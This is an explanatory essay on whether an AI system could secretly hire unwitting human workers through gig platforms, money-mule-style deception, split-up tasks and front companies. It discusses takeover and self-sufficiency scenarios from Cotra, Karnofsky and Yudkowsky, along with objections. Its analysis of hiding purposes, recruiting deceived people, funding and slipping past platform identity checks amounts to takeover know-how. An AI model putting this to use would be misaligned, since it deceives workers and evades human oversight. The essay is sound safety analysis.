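# Unwitting online workers and the employers they cannot identify

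## What it means to work for an unknown employer

An unwitting worker is a person who does a job without knowing who it is for or what it serves. Such work is common, and much of it is harmless. People find single jobs through gig platforms, which are websites and apps that match workers with clients. They may know the client, who sets the job and pays for it, only as a line of text on a phone. Appen, an Australian company that sells language data for training AI systems, claims a workforce of a million people, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). Premise, a San Francisco company whose app pays people to photograph places and answer surveys, says it has 3.5 million contributors in 125 countries. Criminals also rely on people's willingness to work for strangers when they recruit them to move stolen money and goods.

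The subject now matters for AI safety because the unknown client could be an AI system. How much physical work could such a client get from people who do not know who they are working for, and for how long?

### One job from three sides

Photographing a house from the street is ordinary gig work, done for someone who is valuing the property and wants a current picture. ProxyPics, an American company with a panel of more than 180,000 photographers, sells this service, and its page for clients, *Crowdsource*, describes the steps. The client fills in a template on the website or has a program send the order through a software interface (programmatic posting). Clients can add a questionnaire, raise the pay to get a quicker answer, or limit the order to people with a business license. The finished report is usually ready to download in less than a day, and the client never needs to speak to the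 photographer.

ProxyPics sees both the client's request and the worker's photos. It alerts suitable workers near the address. Its app keeps the camera locked until the worker is within range of the right property, and writes the coordinates into every photo. Staff and an AI system then check the photos for quality and signs of fraud.

The worker sees an address, a sun or moon icon showing whether the client wants daylight or night photos, and a timer. According to ProxyPics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a line headed "On Behalf of" "typically" appears below the address. The company tells its workers that most such photos are for valuation. If a suspicious homeowner comes out, the worker can say that ProxyPics subcontracted the job for the client named on that line, and hand over the company's phone number. The client has a day or two to approve the pictures, and the worker is paid only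 after approval.

All the checks in this description are on the worker. ProxyPics can tell whether the photographer stood in front of the right house. The photographer sometimes has a name for the client but, beyond asking ProxyPics, has no obvious way to check whether the name is true or whether anyone is really valuing the house. The same is true of interior jobs, some of which require the worker to walk through every room with the doors open while the app measures the house and draws a floor plan.

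A delivery job tells the worker a little more, such as where to collect and deliver the package, but it may still say very little about the client. In March 2024 Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, went to a house in South Charleston, Ohio, to collect a package. Scammers had sent her. They had been phoning William Brock, who lived there, threatening him and demanding $12,000 in supposed bond money for a relative. According to The Independent's *An Uber driver and an 83-year-old were tricked by the same scammer*, Brock thought she was one of them and shot her six times. Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026) gives his sentence as 21 years to life. The prosecutor said after the verdict that the scammers were still free.

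These clients do not always get away. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Consumer Warning*, police in Parma, also in Ohio, said they had stopped Uber drivers at the victims' doors, explained the situation, followed them to the drop-off point and made arrests there. The drivers knew nothing about the client but could still lead police to the scheme, because somebody had to meet them to take the cash. A photograph is delivered as a download, so it leaves no such physical trail. How well a client stays hidden therefore depends partly on what the job produces.

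### Three facts the worker may lack

Workers in these jobs may not know who the client is, what the job is for, or whether the client is a person or a machine. They may know any two of these things but not the third.

Online workers may be unable to find out who the client is. Ismail (a changed name) left Somalia as a child and did transcription for Appen between 2015 and 2018 from Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-west Kenya. He knew he worked for Appen but not who Appen's customer was, and the platform withheld even his project manager's name. Reporters found that Appen had held $17 million in US military contracts between 2005 and 2020, two of which mentioned Somali. They could not establish that Ismail's jobs were connected to those contracts, and he had little way of finding out whether they were. "Will", who managed teams of Somali workers at Appen, knew that some projects were for military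 agencies but often did not know how the client would use the data.

The purpose of Ismail's work was just as obscure, largely because the recordings he received were short and unrelated. He would open a two-minute recording of someone in a market, then another of someone worried about security in the city. He and his friends asked each other what the work was for and came to no conclusion. Splitting a plan so that no worker sees more than their own part is called compartmentation. Appen may not have meant to conceal anything by handing out short clips, but the practice would also help a client who did want to conceal a purpose.

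Companies sometimes use such concealment as a selling point. In a 2019 presentation to a US special operations task force in Afghanistan, Premise said it could design jobs for its gig workers so as to "safeguard true intent", according to Gizmodo's report on a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Premise replied that the discussion had been hypothetical and did not reflect its work for military clients. Concealment can put workers at risk, because they cannot explain a job to suspicious neighbors if they do not know its purpose. IAPP's *Data collection through mobile phone app raising safety concerns* reports that people in Ukraine were accused of helping Russia pick targets after they photographed certain locations through the Premise app for a research project that had US Defense Department funding.

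Workers may have little evidence of whether a client is human. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job posts on RentAHuman, a new marketplace built so that AI agents (AI systems that act with tools such as email or a payment card) can hire people. About a third of the posts were submitted through software rather than the web form, yet 300 of the 303 were labelled "human". People can post through software too, so the number of machine clients is unknown. But because nearly every post carried the same label, it could not help workers tell which clients were human. On an ordinary platform, the question may never come up. ProxyPics, for example, already takes orders from programs, and nothing in its account of the worker's screen would distinguish an order typed by a clerk from one written by an AI agent.

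### Three states of mind

Being unaware of a crime is different from ignoring signs of it. The clearest terms for this distinction come from the policing of money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on through their own accounts. IC3's *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's internet crime center, sorts them by how much they understand. Unwitting mules do not know they are part of a crime, and generally believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. "Witting" mules ignore the warning signs and keep opening accounts, sometimes after bank staff have cautioned them. Complicit mules knowingly take part in the crime.

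A worker who suspects the truth and avoids finding out is wilfully blind, which is a clearer term than "witting" for this state between ignorance and knowledge. Many courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes it as a "don't ask questions" approach to a doubtful job. Ismail was not wilfully blind, because he did ask, though there was nobody to answer him. Someone who photographs one warehouse for a stranger has little reason to wonder about it. If the same stranger wants photographs of the back gate every night for a month, the photographer has reason to be suspicious, and whether they remain unwitting or become wilfully blind depends on what they do with that suspicion.

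Workers' awareness can change over time. NAAG, the association of American attorneys general, describes money mules' knowledge as a spectrum, and according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), those who ignore the signs generally began as unwitting. This can hurt or help a hidden employer, because a worker who begins to understand may leave or call the police, but may also decide that the pay is worth it.

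Workers can knowingly take part in a crime without knowing who employs them. A money mule, for example, can know that the money is stolen but have no idea who is giving the orders. An AI system could therefore stay hidden while using not only innocent people but also workers who believed they were serving an ordinary criminal, or who suspected as much and preferred not to ask.

### Platforms, fraud and force

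Much anonymous work is lawful. Taskrabbit's *Do Taskers See My Phone Number, Email, or Address?* promises clients that workers will never receive their phone number or email. Premise's terms state that it may sell contributors' data to any company or government.

In a fraudulent job, the employer lies about the work itself. *Public Service Alert Money Mules*, from the inspector general of the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes criminals who offer job seekers convenient remote work as a "payments processor", but the payments are stolen money.

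Other workers are tricked into a job and then forced to continue. IC3 warns that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence if the mules stop. Many workers in scam compounds, which are guarded sites where captives run online fraud, came for a job that did not exist.

These arrangements depend on workers' ignorance to different degrees. On a lawful platform, workers have agreed to know little and may not mind. Joan Kinyua, who heads the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, still wants companies to disclose both the client and the purpose, because a worker may learn too late that a project put other people in danger. A fraudulent job works only while the worker believes the story or is willing to act as if they do. Force can keep people working after they understand everything, but it requires someone who can credibly threaten them and, in a compound, guards.

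### Why an AI system would need people

AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for the end of that dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which she defines as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died.

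Cotra's standard for self-sufficiency is demanding. Just to avoid shutting down, the AI systems would have to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips, and replace whatever wore out. To grow, with technology close to today's, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build new data centers and power sources. Cotra pictures swarms of robots doing this work. Her standard also requires that the systems be deployed, not just capable. An AI system could be able to run a power plant and still not count as self-sufficient if people were running the plants on the day everyone died.

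An AI system that killed everyone before it became self-sufficient would also destroy itself. One that acted against human interests before then would still need people to repair, build, carry and connect things. Cotra notes that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret, and that they might even take over while still relying on people for key physical tasks. That labor could come from deceived workers, open collaborators, or the technicians who already look after power stations and data centers for an employer they can name, and who might carry on for some time without knowing that anything had changed.

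The shortage of capable robots does not settle the matter either. Krook points out that an AI agent can gain the use of people's hands, cars and senses by hiring them, before advanced robotics arrives. He is concerned with crime, where a plan may need a person for only one errand, while Cotra writes about an industrial base.

### One job, or thousands of people for years

Whether a hidden employer can get one job done is a separate question from whether it can keep thousands of people working for years, and evidence on one may be little help in answering the other.

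The house photograph is nearly the ideal single job. It takes one person and a phone, the instructions fit on a screen, and software can check much of the result. If the photographer never turns up, the client can send another. Repairing a transformer or running a chip factory, by contrast, takes trained people with access to the site, who come back day after day, rely on one another and learn how the place runs. They have far more chances to notice something odd than a person who stops outside a house for ten minutes.

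Even when each job is small, the risk of exposing the client grows with the number of jobs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each job has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the client, independently of the others. The chance of completing *n* jobs without exposure is then 0.999 to the power *n*. That is 99.9 percent for one job, about 37 percent for a thousand, and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand.

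The sum is too simple in two ways, which have opposite effects. A client who works through many separate accounts might lose one to exposure and carry on with the rest, and dividing up information limits what any one worker can give away. But jobs are seldom independent. Ismail and his friends compared notes, and in Parma a single driver could lead the police to members of a network across several states. Whether a hidden workforce could last depends heavily on which effect is stronger.

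What it means to work for an unknown employer also depends on how long the workforce would have to last, which is disputed. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a published debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, while Lee believes it might never happen. A hidden employer might therefore need its people for a few years if Cotra is right, or indefinitely if Lee is.

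## The view that a hidden employer can hire people easily

Several writers on AI risk think that an AI system could easily get people to work for it, but they differ on how much work it would need. In the modest version, a few decisive jobs are enough, such as an errand or an afternoon's work in a laboratory. After that, the AI system has either achieved its goal or no longer depends on people. In the ambitious version, unwitting workers can serve as a whole workforce, building, carrying and repairing things for as long as the AI system needs them. Both versions start from the same observations about how hiring works.

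### What makes the hiring look easy

Most small jobs are posted without a reason. Krook records a February 2026 post on RentAHuman that asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man named David at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30. The post gave no reason for the delivery. Workers rarely need to know the purpose of a job like this to do it well, so a hidden employer may not need a cover story. This helps the employer, because workers have little to check when they are given no story.

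Mehta and Deshkumar argue that online marketplaces where software can post jobs make it much easier for attackers to recruit accomplices. Security research commonly assumes that attackers must find them through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, all of which limit how fast they can recruit. Anyone can find a marketplace on the ordinary web, and escrow (payment that a third party holds until the job is done) reduces the worker's need to trust the client. Mehta and Deshkumar compare these marketplaces to services that sell human solutions to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, for as little as a dollar per thousand. The 303 posts they studied drew about 51,000 applications. Their argument is about how easily attackers can find helpers, and they found only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting on their own.

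Somebody must still write the advertisement, answer questions, choose among applicants and notice when a job goes wrong. A human organizer soon runs out of time for this. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) gives a reason to think that AI systems would not. He assumes that training the first AI system that can do anything a remote worker can takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training would then take as much computation as running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year.

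Karnofsky uses this figure to argue that AIs could come to outnumber and outspend humanity. It also matters for hiring, because an AI system could use a small fraction of those copies to give every deceived worker a full-time manager. But the estimate rests on rough assumptions about an AI system arriving around 2036, and one that had escaped onto a few rented servers would have far fewer copies.

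Interviews may be less of an obstacle than they seem. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the book's story about Sable, an escaped AI system that poses as remote freelancers and uses AI-generated video to get through job interviews. Sable is applying for work in those scenes. A client often has an easier time, since platforms like ProxyPics don't involve interviews.

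The AI system also needs money. Small jobs cost little. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, as evidence that an AI system can obtain far more. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), it asked its audience for funds to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in donated cryptocurrency. This is good evidence that an AI system can attract money, but weaker evidence that one could spend it on workers without anyone noticing. Krook points out that a user has to give an AI agent a payment card or a login before it can hire through a platform such as Fiverr or Upwork. Karnofsky suggests that an AI system could sign contracts digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, but does not explain how it would open the bank account.

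Splitting the work into separate jobs then keeps each worker from knowing the overall plan. In one of Krook's examples, an AI agent helping a bank robber hires people to rent a van, drive it to a certain place and teach the robber to pick locks. Someone hired for only one of these jobs might not know that a robbery was planned. Mehta and Deshkumar make the same point about marketplaces, where "workers see only task descriptions, not upstream objectives".

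Krook compares the arrangement to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the full plan. He adds that in such films the plan almost always fails and the mastermind has to come up with another. Compartmentation makes this harder. A driver who finds the road closed cannot judge whether an hour's delay matters, so the AI system has to do all the adapting, using only what its workers think to report.

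If these premises hold, the employer barely needs to persuade anyone. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* recounts a much harder case that Yudkowsky tested in 2002. A person played an AI trapped in a box and had two hours of online chat to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them, but at least two let it out. Since a person played the AI, the experiment provides little evidence about machines. However, a hidden employer would be offering to pay people whom nobody had warned.

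### A few decisive jobs

The modest version of this view appears in its barest form in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at least comparable to a person's. Yudkowsky describes an AGI that orders proteins by email and then bribes or persuades "some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to mix them. In his scenario, the mixture becomes a microscopic factory whose products eventually kill everyone at once.

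In Yudkowsky's scenario, the human does very little. He wants to show that a sufficiently intelligent system could quickly become independent of human infrastructure, so the person doing the lab work is needed only once. That person doesn't have to be wholly innocent either, since the plan allows for a bribe, which is itself a reason for suspicion.

The plan depends almost entirely on the technology. Yudkowsky says that critics used to ask how a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could work out how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts their shapes. Predicting a protein's shape is still far from designing a factory that assembles itself, which nobody has built. Yudkowsky presents the plan as a lower bound on what such a system could do, so a flaw in it would not by itself change his mind. This also makes his argument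 hard to test, because it relies on the possibility of a better plan that nobody has thought of yet.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI could get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking" its users. It adds that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". Only some of these methods produce unwitting workers, because someone who is being blackmailed knows they are being used.

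The supplement's real examples are mixed evidence for hidden employment. A language model that was not trying to gather anyone led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. This shows that AI-written text can draw a crowd, but these people came to enjoy themselves, and nobody needed them to do a job or return the next morning. Users also protested in large numbers when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. They knew they were loyal to an AI, so they are a better example of willing allies than of deceived workers. The supplement also mentions crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Such a boss typically commands people who already know him and may have reason to fear him, while an anonymous client starts with neither advantage.

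According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need people "at first", but not for long. The magazine's writer comments that having to trick or bribe people would reveal an AI system's weakness, since humans could still switch it off. The modest version therefore works best if the few jobs are over before anyone understands them.

Krook's version needs no superintelligence or new technology. The largest organization he imagines begins when a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent hires people on Fiverr to set up a company and arrange meetings, and within weeks the user is shocked to find that they are behind an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook expects AI agents to begin with simpler plans. Still, a "decisive" job may not have to achieve much when the aim is only to complete a crime.

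### Deceived labor as a workforce

Karnofsky comes closest to the ambitious version. He argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. People could shut down the servers they ran on, so the systems would want what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, do research and build robots and weapons. Human helpers would rent or buy it, and because it would officially belong to people, the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect.

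Most of these helpers are allies, and many would know a good deal. In one of Karnofsky's examples, AIs promise people better treatment once the AIs are in charge, an offer that reveals who is making it. He mentions unwitting workers when he describes how AIs might manufacture robots with "(unwitting, or allied) humans" while hiding back doors that would let the AIs take control later. Workers in such a factory could know their employer's name and what they were making without knowing what the robots were for. They may be easier to keep ignorant than gig workers, since an ordinary company with a real product gives its staff little reason for suspicion.

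Karnofsky also argues that the secret would only have to last until a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, because people might then hesitate to attack it even if they could see that something was wrong. An AI system could do some of the work without helpers, such as renting servers by posing as a customer. If people had built only a few advanced AI systems, he thinks one of them could start with "a few human allies" and multiply by renting more computers, which is closer to the modest version.

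Sable's story contains both kinds of labor. In the months after its escape, Sable bribes researchers, runs social media accounts through human proxies and uses an intermediary to place advanced robots in a remote barn. The Spectator adds that the money for the barn comes from someone Sable has manipulated through gambling wins. These are small jobs of the kind the modest version describes.

Sable gets its mass workforce differently, by causing a plague that lets it choose whom to save, partly so that it can keep the people who maintain its data centers. The survivors look after the world's infrastructure alongside a growing number of humanoid robots. They are doing society's ordinary work in an emergency, with help from the AI system that secretly caused it, and were not recruited through a stranger's advertisement.

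Yudkowsky and Soares do not mean the story as a forecast. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. They write that they could have jumped from Sable's first test almost directly to superintelligence. That would have left out the months of proxies, bribes and intermediaries. They evidently do not think their conclusion depends on a long period of deceived labor, and the story is not evidence that such a period would succeed.

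None of these writers argues outright that deceived strangers could keep power stations and chip factories running for years. Their arguments would need stronger premises to support that claim.

| Premise | For a few decisive jobs | For a lasting workforce | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers will act without knowing the real purpose | True of a few people | True of skilled people, day after day | Krook; Mehta and Deshkumar; Yudkowsky, for one person |
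| Platforms make an unknown client credible | Useful, but one willing person is enough | Must extend to jobs that platforms seldom handle | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| AI systems can recruit and manage many people at once | Hardly needed | Essential | Krook, for teams; Cold Takes, indirectly, through the number of copies |
| AI systems can obtain money | A small sum may do | A large and steady income | Cold Takes; AI Frontiers, reporting the book |
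| Compartmentation hides the plan | Until the job is done | While workers cooperate and compare notes | Krook, for single crimes |
| New technology turns a little labor into great power | Essential for takeover, not for crime | Not needed | Yudkowsky; If Anyone Builds It |

Robots could make the ambitious version easier to achieve, because the deception would have to last only until machines replaced the workers. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and a capable AI system might supply better software. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told The Spectator that he had built more robots than anyone else and that "we can do pathetically little with them". He expects their deployment to take far longer than people imagine, which he concludes would leave time to stop a hostile AI. His doubts have little bearing on the modest version, which needs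 no robots. In the ambitious version, however, slower deployment would mean that the workers had to be kept from discovering their employer's identity for longer.

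## The view that such labor is too shallow and short-lived to rely on

On this view, a hidden client could hire a thousand strangers this week but probably wouldn't get much useful work out of them. Some would cut corners, others would quit or start asking questions, and the jobs that matter most to AI systems, such as running a chip factory, are rarely open to strangers. Most of the writers who make these points were discussing other subjects, such as how fast AI will spread through the economy, so applying their points to deceived workers is an inference.

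Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University provide the general framework for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to modify its environment. They expect capability to keep growing, but think people can prevent it from turning into dangerous amounts of power. Hiring people is one way for a system to convert capability into power. An AI system that can design a factory gains little until somebody builds the factory, and the plan can fail because of any person, permit or payment it depends on.

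Organizations' slowness to change offers little protection here, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for them to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are best known for arguing that this slowness means AI will take decades to transform the economy, acknowledge the point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Doubts about a hidden employer therefore have to rest on the labor itself.

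### Checking work from a distance

A remote client sees only what the worker sends. This creates what economists call moral hazard, because the worker decides how much effort to make and the client cannot observe it. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, studied how to design pay under these conditions. The employers he studied were ordinary firms, but the problem is worse for a client who can never visit.

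Suppose a job pays $25, and doing it properly costs the worker $10 in time and fuel. The worker could stay at home and send a faked report instead. If the client pays nothing for fakes it catches, a worker who cares only about money will do the job honestly when

*c* ≤ *p*(*w* + *V*)

where *c* is the cost of doing the work, *p* the chance that the client catches a fake, *w* the pay, and *V* the value of future work the worker would lose. For a one-off job *V* is zero, so the client has to catch at least 40 percent of fakes. If the worker expects another $75 from the same client, catching 10 percent is enough.

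Regular work therefore makes people more careful. But it also lets them see more of what the client is doing, so a hidden employer has to trade reliability against secrecy.

Those who think the labor is usable can reply that *p* is already high for many jobs. ProxyPics keeps the camera locked until the photographer reaches the right address. A worker could also wear a camera and let an AI system watch the whole job. Some work can be checked by its result, since a server that a technician has plugged in either comes online or does not. But cameras and quick tests miss some faults. A badly fitted connector may work for six months and then overheat, long after the client has paid the worker.

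A client can also guard against cheating by hiring several people for the same job. If one worker in five sends a fake, independently of the others, two workers will both cheat in only one job in 25, and three in only one in 125. This costs little for photographs, but it works less well if the cheats all copy the same old picture from the internet, because their reports will then agree. Two people also cannot separately repair the same pump. The client can send a second person to inspect the repair, but that person has to understand pumps and will also know about the job.

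Even an honest worker needs to know what to do when something unexpected happens. Hart's part of the prize was for work on incomplete contracts, agreements that cannot cover every situation in advance. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly observe that stating exactly what one wants is a surprisingly large part of the effort of outsourcing. They quote Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who, besides driving, watch the temperature of their freight, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs and deal with paperwork. Levy argues that these duties are hard to automate. They would also be hard to list for a stranger, and a driver who doesn't know what the cargo is for may not know which problems matter.

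An AI manager could fill many of these gaps by answering questions as they arise, at any hour. This would help a client more than a longer contract would. The worker would still have to notice a problem, unless the client had cameras and sensors that could detect it first.

### Skilled work and the people around it

Much industrial skill is tacit, learned by doing the work and never written down. Lee, in his debate with Cotra, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes the same argument in a post about an AI system that kills everyone. Each step in making advanced chips has only a few key suppliers,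 engineers pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found that knowledge difficult to copy.

This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to run a chip factory with gig workers, because the client would have to find people who already had the skills or spend years training them. In many places an electrician needs a license, and accepting a job on an app does not get someone into a power station. Colleagues inside will want to know who sent the new worker and why they are opening a particular cabinet.

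Automation may remove jobs faster than it removes the difficulty of describing work to strangers. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, such as repairing a robot when it breaks. If he is right, much of the remaining human work will be exceptions, which are the hardest to describe in advance.

Cotra replies to the argument from tacit knowledge that companies may train AI systems on these skills because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system might learn an unfamiliar task from textbooks and by trial and error. The people involved would then need less expertise. She describes an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled workers, who wear head cameras and take direction from the AI through earpieces, while millions of robots do most of the physical work.

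Lee accepts that such an arrangement could become possible long before robots can replace people entirely. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, partly because the jobs are so spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be at the mine. He also doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. That doubt applies less to deceived workers than to people who know an AI is in charge. Warehouse staff already take instructions through headsets, and someone who believes the instructions come from an ordinary company has no special reason to rebel.

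### The front company

The best reply to most of these objections is that an unidentified employer could use a front company instead of gig workers. A front company is a business that conceals who controls it or its real purpose. It could have a lawful product, an office and human managers, and recruit skilled people through ordinary advertisements. It would train them, obtain licenses and sign contracts for access to industrial sites. Colleagues would have fewer awkward questions because they would all work for the same apparently normal employer. The managers could inspect the work in person, which removes much of the problem of distance.

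Crypto AG shows how long skilled people can work for an owner they do not know about. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought this Swiss maker of encryption machines in 1970 and sold governments around the world machines whose messages they could read. Most of the staff did not know. Some engineers noticed weaknesses in the machines and became suspicious, but the CIA kept control of the company until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the arrangement in 2020.

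An AI system would find Crypto AG's arrangement hard to copy. Two governments protected the company, and a few people at the top knew the truth and could deal with suspicious engineers face to face. An AI system would need human directors who either cooperated knowingly or never insisted on meeting the owner. It would also have to satisfy banks, tax offices and safety inspectors for years. Narayanan and Kapoor count financial controls and safety regulations among the layers of protection against a dangerous AI system. They are discussing AI systems that organizations use to make important decisions, but the same controls would apply to a front company. The weakness of these controls is that an inspector checks whether a factory is safe and has little reason to ask who writes the director's emails.

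A front company also attracts more attention as it grows. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the same point about machines, arguing that robotic infrastructure that could replace humanity would have to be roughly as large as the world economy and could be difficult to hide.

An AI system may not need to control the whole supply chain, though. AI Impacts argues that enslaving or perfectly persuading everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. That is plausible, but while the economy is working normally, a customer can buy chips without persuading the engineers of anything, since they already make chips for buyers they never meet. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it overlooked partial solutions of this general kind because it didn't consider the problem from the AI's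 side. The post gives the lifetime of the processors that run AI systems as five to seven years, so an AI system with enough of them would not have to replace them all at once. Buying chips this way would become much harder if people discovered who the buyer was, or if the AI system damaged the economy that supplied it.

### Workers who leave or become suspicious

A gig worker who finishes one job has no obligation to take the client's next one. This matters little if the next job is taking another photograph. The RentAHuman posts that Mehta and Deshkumar studied drew roughly 168 applications each, so a client there could easily replace a worker who left. But most of those applicants could not replace a worker who had spent three months learning to maintain a cooling system.

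Suspicion creates a different problem, because a suspicious worker who leaves may go to the police. An AI system may not be able to talk the worker round. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that some tests of AI persuasion asked people only whether they believed a claim, while in others the most people could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and persuading someone to do something dangerous is much harder.

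Even if this prediction is right, it does not rule out hidden employment. An unwitting worker thinks the job is in their interest because it pays, so they may need no persuasion. A client also does not have to be more persuasive than a trained human, since human fraudsters already persuade people to do harmful work. The prediction matters more once a worker understands the risk. The client can then offer more money, which may itself seem suspicious, or drop the worker and hope they say nothing.

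### Payment records and the example of crime

Paying people creates evidence. The platform has the client's account and card details, the bank has a record of the transfer, and the worker has the messages. Investigators can use these records to connect jobs that looked unrelated to the workers. Splitting up the work hides the plan from them, but does little to hide it from someone who can see all the payments. AI agents may not be good at covering such tracks. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) describes recent rogue agents as "incompetent at hiding their traces", though Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in it that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

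Records help only if somebody looks at them. A payment for photographing a house looks like thousands of others, and the account that sent it may belong to someone who was also deceived. If a client spreads jobs across several platforms, the pattern is harder for any one company to see.

Criminals have strong reasons to use deceived workers who cannot identify them, and they have had years to experiment. Yet the best-known jobs they give such workers are simple, such as passing on money or collecting a package, and the arrangement often ends when a bank or the worker notices something wrong. If deceived strangers could reliably do complicated work, one might expect organized crime to depend on them for much more.

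The other side can explain this pattern differently. Most fraudsters want money, so they ask people to move money and have no need for complicated projects such as a hidden power station. They also have few managers, a limit that Karnofsky's argument suggests an AI system with many copies would not share. The known cases are mostly ones that somebody discovered, which makes deceived labor look shorter-lived than it is. These explanations weaken the evidence from crime, but they do not supply an example of deceived strangers running something complicated.

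Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of misuse partly supports the opposing view. They describe a phishing attack (an attempt to steal passwords with fake emails) in which no individual task is malicious. An AI model asked to write one persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows how the pieces fit together. A human worker with one small piece of a plan is in much the same position. They conclude that defenses should concentrate where an attack would do its damage. Applied to hired labor, that means relying less on workers to recognize a harmful plan and more on whoever controls the dangerous materials, equipment or site. For biological attacks, their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking access to dangerous materials.

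### Disagreements that evidence can help settle

The two sides disagree partly about future technology, which no study of today's workers can settle. But they also make different assumptions about matters that people can investigate now:

1. Can clients hide? The answer depends on which platforms and banks check a customer's identity before the first job, and on whether the name they obtain leads to the person or system giving the orders.
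2. Can AI systems manage people? Doubters expect them to fail when a worker is late or sends a misleading report. Cases in which AI agents have hired and directed real people can show whether they do.
3. How long do workers stay unwitting? Money mules and people who forward stolen goods provide the closest evidence, because banks, police and researchers have recorded when and how some of them found out.
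4. Can a client buy dangerous jobs? Someone who will deliver a cold drink to a stranger may refuse to start a fire, and a laboratory may ask questions that a delivery driver would not.
5. Does the law deter people? Workers and platforms have more reason to ask questions if ignorance is a poor defense, provided they know this and expect someone to enforce it.
6. Do small jobs add up? A client may complete a thousand errands and still be unable to keep one power station running, because the station needs the same trained people to come back the next morning.

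## Whether platforms know who their clients are

A gig platform usually knows which account and payment card were used to order a job. It may not know who controls the account or why the client wants the work done. A hidden employer can therefore pass every check that only verifies that an account belongs to a real person.

### What a client has to show

When a client joins, a working email address or phone number shows only that somebody can receive messages there. An identity document is better evidence, particularly if the platform compares it with a live picture of the client's face. If the client is a business, the platform can look it up in a company register, which normally names its directors but may not reveal who gives them orders.

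Software or staff may review the job description before workers see it. When the client pays, the platform also gets the details of a card or bank account, whose owner a bank has probably identified. Escrow shows the worker that the client has the money, but not where it came from. Many platforms also forbid clients and workers to arrange payment outside the platform, which protects the platform's commission and keeps messages and payments where its investigators can read them. Workers may be able to review the client after the job, so a client who hires often builds up a history.

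Using several checks together may add less protection than it seems to. If each of four independent checks stopped half of all dishonest clients, only one dishonest client in 16 would get through. But a client who has borrowed a real person's account may pass the email, card and identity checks together, because all three lead to the same person. In the worst case, where any client who passes one check passes them all, half of the dishonest clients would still get through.

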